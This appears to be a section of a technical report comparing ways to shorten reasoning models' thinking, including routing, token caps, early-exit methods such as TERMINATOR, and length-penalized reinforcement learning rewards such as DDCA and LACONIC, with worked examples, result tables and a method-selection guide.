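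The OpenAI and Anthropic documentation discussed earlier, by contrast, explains how customers can use effort settings, but not how the companies trained their models to respond to them. Outsiders can't tell from it whether a model's reward penalized token use, what length cap the model trained under, or how its training formula weighted long answers. If the reward did penalize token use, they also can't tell whether the company based the penalty on the user's time and money or on its own computing bill.

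The experiments can't fill this gap, because nearly all of them use models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on mathematics, and a leading developer may have corrected the length division long ago. Customers can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, or state a deadline and see how the model responds. But changing the formula or the cap requires retraining the model, which only its developer can do unless the company releases the weights.

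## Changing when a model stops

A developer can change when a model stops without retraining it. They can decide before each question whether the model should think at all (routing), cap how long it may think, or monitor the thinking and end it partway through (early exit). A developer with the model's weights can also retrain it to stop sooner. Retraining is harder to undo and affects every user at once, so it makes sense to try the other options first.

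Early exit requires software that can read the model's thinking as it is generated and insert the end-of-thinking token. Customers can't do this when the provider hides the thinking, so they can only use routing, effort settings and caps.

### The best possible result for each approach

Guan and colleagues used their truncation measurements to calculate how well routing, caps and early exit could do with perfect choices. For a token budget *B*, they looked for the stopping points that give

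the highest average *P*, with average *L* no greater than *B*

As before, *P* is the share of right answers at a stopping point and *L* is the number of thinking tokens up to it. The approaches differ only in which stopping points they can choose. Full thinking gave an average of 72.3% right answers across the six models and four groups of questions.

| Approach | What it chooses | Budget needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy | Budget needed for that accuracy |
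|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No thinking or full thinking for each question | 71.4% of full length | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Caps | One token limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trajectory | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

Routing gains little because the models averaged only 36% without thinking. Most questions need some thinking, and routing can only turn thinking fully on or off.

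In this framework, the best early-exit plan can never do worse than the best routing plan or the best plan for setting caps, because early exit can reproduce any plan of either kind. A cap of zero is the same as no thinking and a very high cap is the same as full thinking, so caps can reproduce any routing plan. Early exit can reproduce any cap by stopping each trajectory where the cap would have stopped it.

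Early exit can match the accuracy of the best fixed cap with fewer tokens. Suppose a model attempts a question twice and finds the answer after 500 tokens in one attempt and 2,000 in the other. A cap must be at least 2,000 tokens to get both right, so the two attempts use at least 4,000 tokens if both run to the cap. Early exit uses only 2,500 if it stops each attempt as soon as the model finds the answer.

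This ordering assumes perfect choices. A real exit rule that misjudges the thinking can easily do worse than a sensible cap. The 81% is also too optimistic, because it is the average accuracy at each trajectory's peak and so has the problems of luck and hindsight described earlier. Luck inflates the estimate for early exit most, because each of its choices rests on 16 sampled answers, while a cap's accuracy on a question rests on 256 (16 answers for each of 16 trajectories).

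Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each kind:

- **ThinkSwitcher** (routing) predicts a model's accuracy on a question with and without thinking, and turns thinking on if the difference is large enough.
- **Predictive Scheduling** (caps) predicts how many tokens a question needs.
- **ThinkBrake** (early exit) compares the end-of-thinking token with the most likely alternative at the end of each step, and stops if their log-probabilities are close enough.

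All three methods fell short of the ideal for their approach. Guan and colleagues show the shortfalls in a chart but don't state their size. They also had to adapt the methods, which may have made some of them perform worse. For example, they trained the cap predictor on the average of the trajectories' best stopping points. If three trajectories peak at 500 tokens and one at 4,500, the average is 1,500, which is too long for the first three and too short for the fourth.

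### When a single cap is good enough

The ideal results don't count the tokens used to decide when to stop, such as the trial answers that some early-exit rules generate. In the earlier question about Allen's age, Qwen3-32B used 1,060 thinking tokens, and Dong and colleagues elicited trial answers of four or five tokens each. A rule that checked at every planned point and stopped at 768 thinking tokens would generate 796 tokens in all. A fixed cap of 512 would generate 517 and also get the right answer.

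Those 28 extra tokens add little cost if the server keeps its internal record of the text so far. Otherwise, the software has to resend the thinking for every trial answer and each time the model resumes. In this example, that comes to 3,328 re-sent tokens, more than three times the length of the original thinking, although providers usually charge less for input than for output.

Dong and colleagues compared a learned exit rule with the simplest alternative, the same cap on thinking for every question. Their rule is a small classifier that takes the trial answers and their probabilities as input. They trained it to predict whether stopping now would give a wrong answer where full thinking would give a right one, rather than whether the current answer is right.

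Across 15 combinations of model and question set, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the single cap saved 20.5%. The gap between them varied widely. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, and with at most 5% of questions lost, the cap saved 33.6% and the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the learned rule saved 14.3 points less than the cap.

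The better choice also depends on the share of questions the operator is willing to lose. In 8 of the 15 combinations, it changed at least once as that share rose from 5% to 20%. Across the trial-answer prices tested, an operator who always used the learned rule could miss out on up to 27.4 points of savings. Using a labelled sample to choose between the two kept the shortfall to at most 4.0 points, except on a task with only 99 labelled questions, where it reached 11.6.

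A developer should therefore try a single cap before building anything more complicated, and judge an exit rule by what it saves beyond that cap. Many papers on early exit compare their method only with full thinking, which makes almost any rule look useful.

### Stopping once the answer has appeared

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) stops a model's thinking without using trial answers. At every thinking token, it predicts from the model's hidden state whether the model has already reached the answer it will eventually give. It ends the thinking when most of the last ten predictions are yes.

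To train this predictor, Nagle and colleagues collected complete trajectories on mathematics, science and programming questions. Another reasoning model found where each trajectory first reached the final answer, and tried again if the passage it chose didn't contain that answer. Tokens before that point got the label 0 and the rest got the label 1. The predictor is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small output stage added, so it can use the whole trajectory so far.

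TERMINATOR shortened thinking by 14% to 55% on average across MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and the programming set HumanEval. In 14 of 16 pairings of model and question set, no other tested method beat it on both accuracy and length. DynaSoR often cut more tokens but lost much more accuracy.

With the predictor, the average time per response on MATH-500 problems also fell, from 32.7 seconds to 14.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 43.4 to 18.8 for Qwen3-14B. It slowed the generation of each token by 11% and 8%, respectively, but the shorter thinking more than made up for that. These times come from a server handling one request at a time, so a busy service might see a different gain.

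TERMINATOR addresses the tendency of models to keep thinking long after their answer is settled, which the forum study found in Qwen3-1.7B. Its training labels mark the model's own final answer, right or wrong. The training data is easy to produce because nobody needs an answer key, but the system also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model reaches a right answer and later abandons it for a wrong one, TERMINATOR is trained to wait for the wrong one.

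The ten-token vote guards against a stray prediction, but ten neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and can easily be wrong together. The system tends to stop later on unfamiliar questions. A version trained only on programming kept 96% of the thinking on GPQA, and it was more accurate there than a version trained on science questions. This is a fairly safe failure, because the system shortens the thinking less but doesn't make the answer worse. An operator would notice that the system cuts less thinking when the mix of questions changes.

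### Pricing the next stretch of thinking

Two other methods try to estimate directly whether more thinking is worthwhile, which a system can't determine just by detecting that the answer has appeared. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) adds to a reasoning model a small component that predicts how the expected reward will change with further thinking. The operator sets a price per token, and the system stops when the predicted gain no longer justifies that price.

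Because the predictor covers many future lengths, the system can predict a gain several thousand tokens away that a rule based only on the next step would miss. Zabounidis and colleagues report up to 26% less computation than fixed cut-offs at the same accuracy. A later version of *Re-FORC* reports up to 24%.

*OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a separate stopping policy by reinforcement learning. After each step of reasoning, the policy gives a probability of stopping, so the chance that the thinking ends at step *i* is

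(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ᵢ₋₁) × *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the probability of stopping at step *i* if the model gets that far. The training aims for a policy that continues only when the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the cost of the extra tokens.

This is the standard from the beginning of the report, with the operator's price in place of the user's. Both methods could serve users well if that price included users' waiting time. Both also depend on good predictions. If the predictor is too pessimistic about hard questions, the model will stop too early on the questions where users most need it to continue. An operator should therefore compare predicted and actual gains separately for easy and hard questions.

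### What a simple length penalty rewards

Retraining can remove the need for a separate system that watches the thinking. The obvious method is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. In a common version, set out by Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, a response of *L* tokens earns

reward = 1 − γ*L* if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Here γ is the penalty per token. Suppose a model could answer a set of questions either thoroughly, using 6,000 tokens and being right 90% of the time, or quickly, using 1,000 tokens and being right 60% of the time.

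| Habit | Expected reward, 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | Expected reward, 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.88 = **0.79** | 90 − 12 = **78 cents** |
| Quick | 0.6 × 0.90 = **0.54** | 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.59 | 60 − 2 = 58 cents |

The last column assumes that a right answer is worth 100 cents to the user and that a thousand tokens cost 2 cents. At those values, the user is clearly better off with the thorough habit. The steeper penalty still favours the quick habit, because it weights tokens at five times their cost to the user. Any penalty above about 0.06 per thousand tokens favours the quick habit.

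A developer could therefore set the penalty to match users' actual costs, but those costs differ between users, and training applies the same penalty for all of them. The strength of a given penalty's effect is also hard to predict, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

### Why the penalty lands on the wrong answers

Peng and colleagues identify two reasons why simple penalties damage accuracy. One is a diluted baseline. GRPO compares each response with the average reward in its group, which includes the wrong answers. If *n* of *G* responses are right and the right ones average *L̄* tokens, a right response of *L* tokens has this advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

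advantage = (1 − *n*/*G*) − γ(*L* − (*n*/*G*)*L̄*)

A fair comparison would subtract *L̄*, the average length of a right answer, from each right answer's length, but the formula subtracts only a fraction of it. Suppose two of eight responses are right, both use 4,000 tokens, and γ is 0.1 per thousand tokens. Both are of average length for a right answer, so a fair comparison would deduct nothing. The formula subtracts only 1,000 tokens from each length, which leaves a penalty of 0.3 and lowers each response's advantage from 0.75 to 0.45.

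The other reason is that the same penalty applies to questions of every difficulty. At the same rate, a right answer that needs 12,000 tokens would earn −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer would earn. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones.

Their own results don't fit this account very well. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with several rewards. They used no length penalty with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the others in its group.

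| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| RLOO, no length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| GRPO with simple penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The simple penalty did most of its harm on the grade-school problems, where it removed three quarters of the thinking and lowered accuracy by 5 points. It removed only a sixth of the thinking on AIME.

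GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains this. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are right, half with 900 tokens and half with 1,100. Their rewards are 0.91 and 0.89. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the short responses get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1. Making γ ten times smaller would not change these advantages, because the reward differences and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. So even a tiny penalty can strongly favour shorter answers on easy questions. The same division also undoes the dilution in the earlier example. With two equally long right answers out of eight, the final advantage is 1.73 with or without the penalty.

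### Rescaling the length reward

Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, keeps correctness and length apart until the end:

advantage = accuracy advantage − β × length advantage

DDCA compares the length of a right answer only with the lengths of other right answers to the same question. A formula converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1, so that one extreme response can't dominate. DDCA then multiplies the length advantage by the share of responses that were right. This weakens the pressure to be brief on hard questions, so length hardly matters when only one response in eight is right.

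As the table shows, this matched the accuracy of ordinary RLOO training on GSM8K with 37% fewer tokens. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 68.5% with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 for RLOO. With DeepScaleR, a model that had already had more reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2% and length from 4,522 tokens to 3,095. The abstract's figure of about 60% fewer tokens on GSM8K holds for DeepScaleR, but the cut was 28% for the DeepSeek model.

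DDCA needs several right answers to the same question before it can compare their lengths. It measures length relative to the spread of lengths in the group, so a difference of 200 tokens can count as much as one of 4,000. On a question the model always gets right, DDCA keeps pushing it towards shorter answers even when there is little left to cut. A developer therefore has reason to watch accuracy on easy questions, where this pressure is strongest.

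### Length collapse

A length reward can also remove the thinking almost completely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, call this length collapse. They trained three ordinary language models to reason, rewarding either correctness alone or correctness plus one of several length rewards. With the cosine length reward, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9 tokens per response, compared with 697 when trained on correctness alone. Its average accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 15.9%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give.

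A Qwen model trained in the same way wrote only the boxed answer when asked to solve a simple inequality. The answer was right, so looking at that response alone wouldn't have revealed a problem. Nor would the training curve, because the reward kept rising as the responses got shorter. Wang and colleagues also describe training collapse, which is easier to spot because length and reward fall together.

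Their remedy replaces the token count with a judgment of the text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score solutions for conciseness from 0.1 to 1, and used the score only when the answer was right:

reward = *C* × [1 + α × conciseness × (*s* + *d*)]

*C* is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the weight of the conciseness score. The term *s* falls from 1 to about 0.37 during training, and *d* rises from 1 to 2.72 as the share of correct responses increases.

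Compared with rewarding correctness alone, multiplying the reward by a conciseness score raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 39.3% to 42.5% and cut length from 745 tokens to 597. Much of the average gain came from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 55.0%, or five more problems solved out of 40. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. Adding the conciseness score to the reward instead of multiplying by it lowered the accuracy reward on validation questions by 9.8%.

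Multiplying can still lead to the mistake in the earlier example. Halfway through training, with α at 1 and three quarters of responses right, *s* + *d* is about 2.7. If the thorough habit gets a conciseness score of 0.3 and the quick one 0.9, their expected rewards are 1.6 and 2.1. The quick habit still gets the higher reward, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

The scores are another risk. Wang and colleagues produced them by asking a larger model to mark solutions down for, among other things, "additional confirmation or verification". A model trained on these scores may learn to drop checks that catch mistakes along with those that waste time. A developer could detect this by comparing how often the model corrects itself in its thinking before and after training.

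### One budget and an adjustable penalty

The methods so far all require the developer to choose the strength of the penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the developer choose an average length instead, and adjust the penalty during training to reach it. For a budget of *B* tokens, a response earns

reward = *C* − λ × max((*L* − *B*)/*B*, 0)

After each batch, the training program changes the multiplier λ:

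new λ = λ + η × (average length/*B* − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

λ rises when the responses in a batch are too long on average, which increases the penalty for tokens beyond the budget, and falls when they are short enough. Once the model stays within the budget, λ can fall to zero, and the model then trains on correctness alone. If *B* is 2,000 and λ is 0.2, a right answer of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9, and one of 2,000 tokens or fewer gets 1. The ceiling on λ keeps it low enough that a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

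The penalty is zero below the budget so that the model isn't rewarded for making its responses ever shorter. When Liu and colleagues used a penalty that did reward this, length collapsed early in training and the responses became useless. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, that version reached 47.4% accuracy with 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for LACONIC.

They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, with a cap of about 4,000 tokens during training. The averages cover four sets of problems.

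| Model and training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, before | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% | 8,140 |
| With GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% | 6,122 |
| With LACONIC, *B* = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% | 3,976 |
| DeepSeek, before | 46.7% | 9,940 | 30.0% | 15,218 |
| With GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 | 25.8% | 9,090 |
| With LACONIC, *B* = 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 | 24.2% | 5,140 |

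Both accuracy averages fell after LACONIC retraining, and AIME accuracy fell by 4 and 6 points, although the abstract says that LACONIC preserves or improves accuracy. Whether the token savings justify the lost accuracy depends on the user. On AIME, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 5.8 points, and it used about 10,000 fewer tokens per problem. If a right answer is worth 100 cents, the retraining benefits the user only when a thousand tokens cost more than about 0.6 cents, including the value of the time spent waiting.

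Because the budget is an average, short answers to easy questions in principle leave room for long answers to hard ones, but the penalty only partly allows this. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, and half the answers take 1,000 tokens and half take 3,000. The batch meets the budget, so λ doesn't change. If λ is above zero, every 3,000-token answer is still penalized, while a 1,000-token answer could double in length without penalty. The pressure to shorten therefore falls on long answers, which may be why performance dropped most on AIME.

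Choosing a budget is easier than choosing a penalty, but it still takes judgment. On DeepScaleR, lowering the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 cut the average length from 2,462 tokens to 1,643 and accuracy from 50.3% to 47.1%. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't help much, because it only limits the loss in reward to the budget divided by the maximum length, which allows a loss of 50 points for a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000. In practice, a λ that stays at its ceiling is a sign that the budget is too tight for the questions.

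### Giving credit to parts of the thinking

All these rewards score a response as a whole. If a correct response contains one useful check followed by three useless ones, training makes all four more likely or all four less likely. Over many responses, training should favor the useful check over the useless ones, but the signal is weak.

A trainer could instead score each segment by how much it changes the chance of a right answer, as measured by truncation probing. In the 2,000-token trajectory used earlier to explain the method, accuracy went from 25% to 62.5%, 87.5%, 87.5% and finally 75%, so the four segments would score +37.5, +25, 0 and −12.5 percentage points. Only the last segment, where the model drifts away from the right answer, would get a negative score. A small penalty per token would also discourage the third segment, which didn't improve accuracy.

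This needs far more computation, since the model has to answer many times at every boundary. With few answers per boundary, much of the measured change would be due to chance. It could also penalize a segment that explores a wrong idea just before the model finds a better one, because answers forced at that point would be wrong. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that a forced answer can be a poor guide to the model's final answer. If this problem occurred, the model would stop exploring alternatives after such training.

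A model can also learn from examples to stop sooner, without a length penalty, as in Huang and colleagues' SAGE-GRPO. If users need different lengths at different times, training the model to follow a stated budget avoids fixing one length for everyone.

### What the savings leave out

Nearly all these results are measured in tokens. Nagle and colleagues measured response times directly. Dong and colleagues found that average response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated, on a server that could reuse the thinking it had already processed. They also varied the price of trial answers. The papers led by Guan, Peng, Wang and Liu report accuracy and token counts for users, but not waiting times or prices. Liu and colleagues measured time and memory only for training.

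The questions are just as narrow, coming from mathematics, science, programming and multiple-choice exams, where a program can check the answer. Liu and colleagues leave dialogue, summarization and programming to future work. Several of the methods wouldn't carry over directly to tasks without a checkable answer. TERMINATOR looks for the first appearance of a final answer, which an essay doesn't have, and the length rewards need a reliable way to tell right from wrong. A developer whose users mostly want writing or advice would first need people to judge the quality of responses at different thinking lengths.

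### Choosing a method

| Method | When to consider it | What it needs | Main risk | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Many questions need no thinking at all | A predictor of which questions need thinking | Skipping thinking on hard questions | Accuracy jumps when the skipped questions run again with thinking |
| One cap for all questions | As the baseline for everything else | Labelled questions, and room for the answer after the cap | Cutting off hard questions | Lost answers are concentrated among the longest runs |
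| Exit based on trial answers | It beats the cap on your own questions | Access to the thinking, labelled questions and a server that can reuse text | Stopping on a confident mistake | Full thinking gets right many questions that early exit gets wrong |
| TERMINATOR | The model keeps rechecking settled answers | Hidden states and thousands of labelled trajectories | Preserving the model's mistakes | Savings vanish on new kinds of question, or the model goes on thinking in its answer |
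| Re-FORC or OS-Pruner | Users' costs are known | A trained predictor or stopping policy, and a price per token | Giving up too soon on hard questions | Extra thinking helps more than the system predicted |
| Simple length penalty | Only as a comparison for better rewards | Model weights and checkable answers | Rewarding quick, unreliable answers | Length falls and reward rises, but accuracy on new questions drops |
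| DDCA | Training questions vary widely in difficulty | Several right answers per question | Endless pressure on easy questions | Accuracy falls on easy questions first |
| Conciseness scores | Token counts have caused length collapse | A second model to score the text | Discouraging useful checks | The model stops correcting its own mistakes |
| LACONIC | You know the average length you can afford | A token budget and checkable answers | Squeezing hard questions | λ stays at its ceiling, or accuracy falls mainly on long questions |
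| Credit for each segment | You can afford many forced answers per trajectory | Repeated answers at each boundary | Punishing exploration that would have paid off | The model stops trying alternatives |
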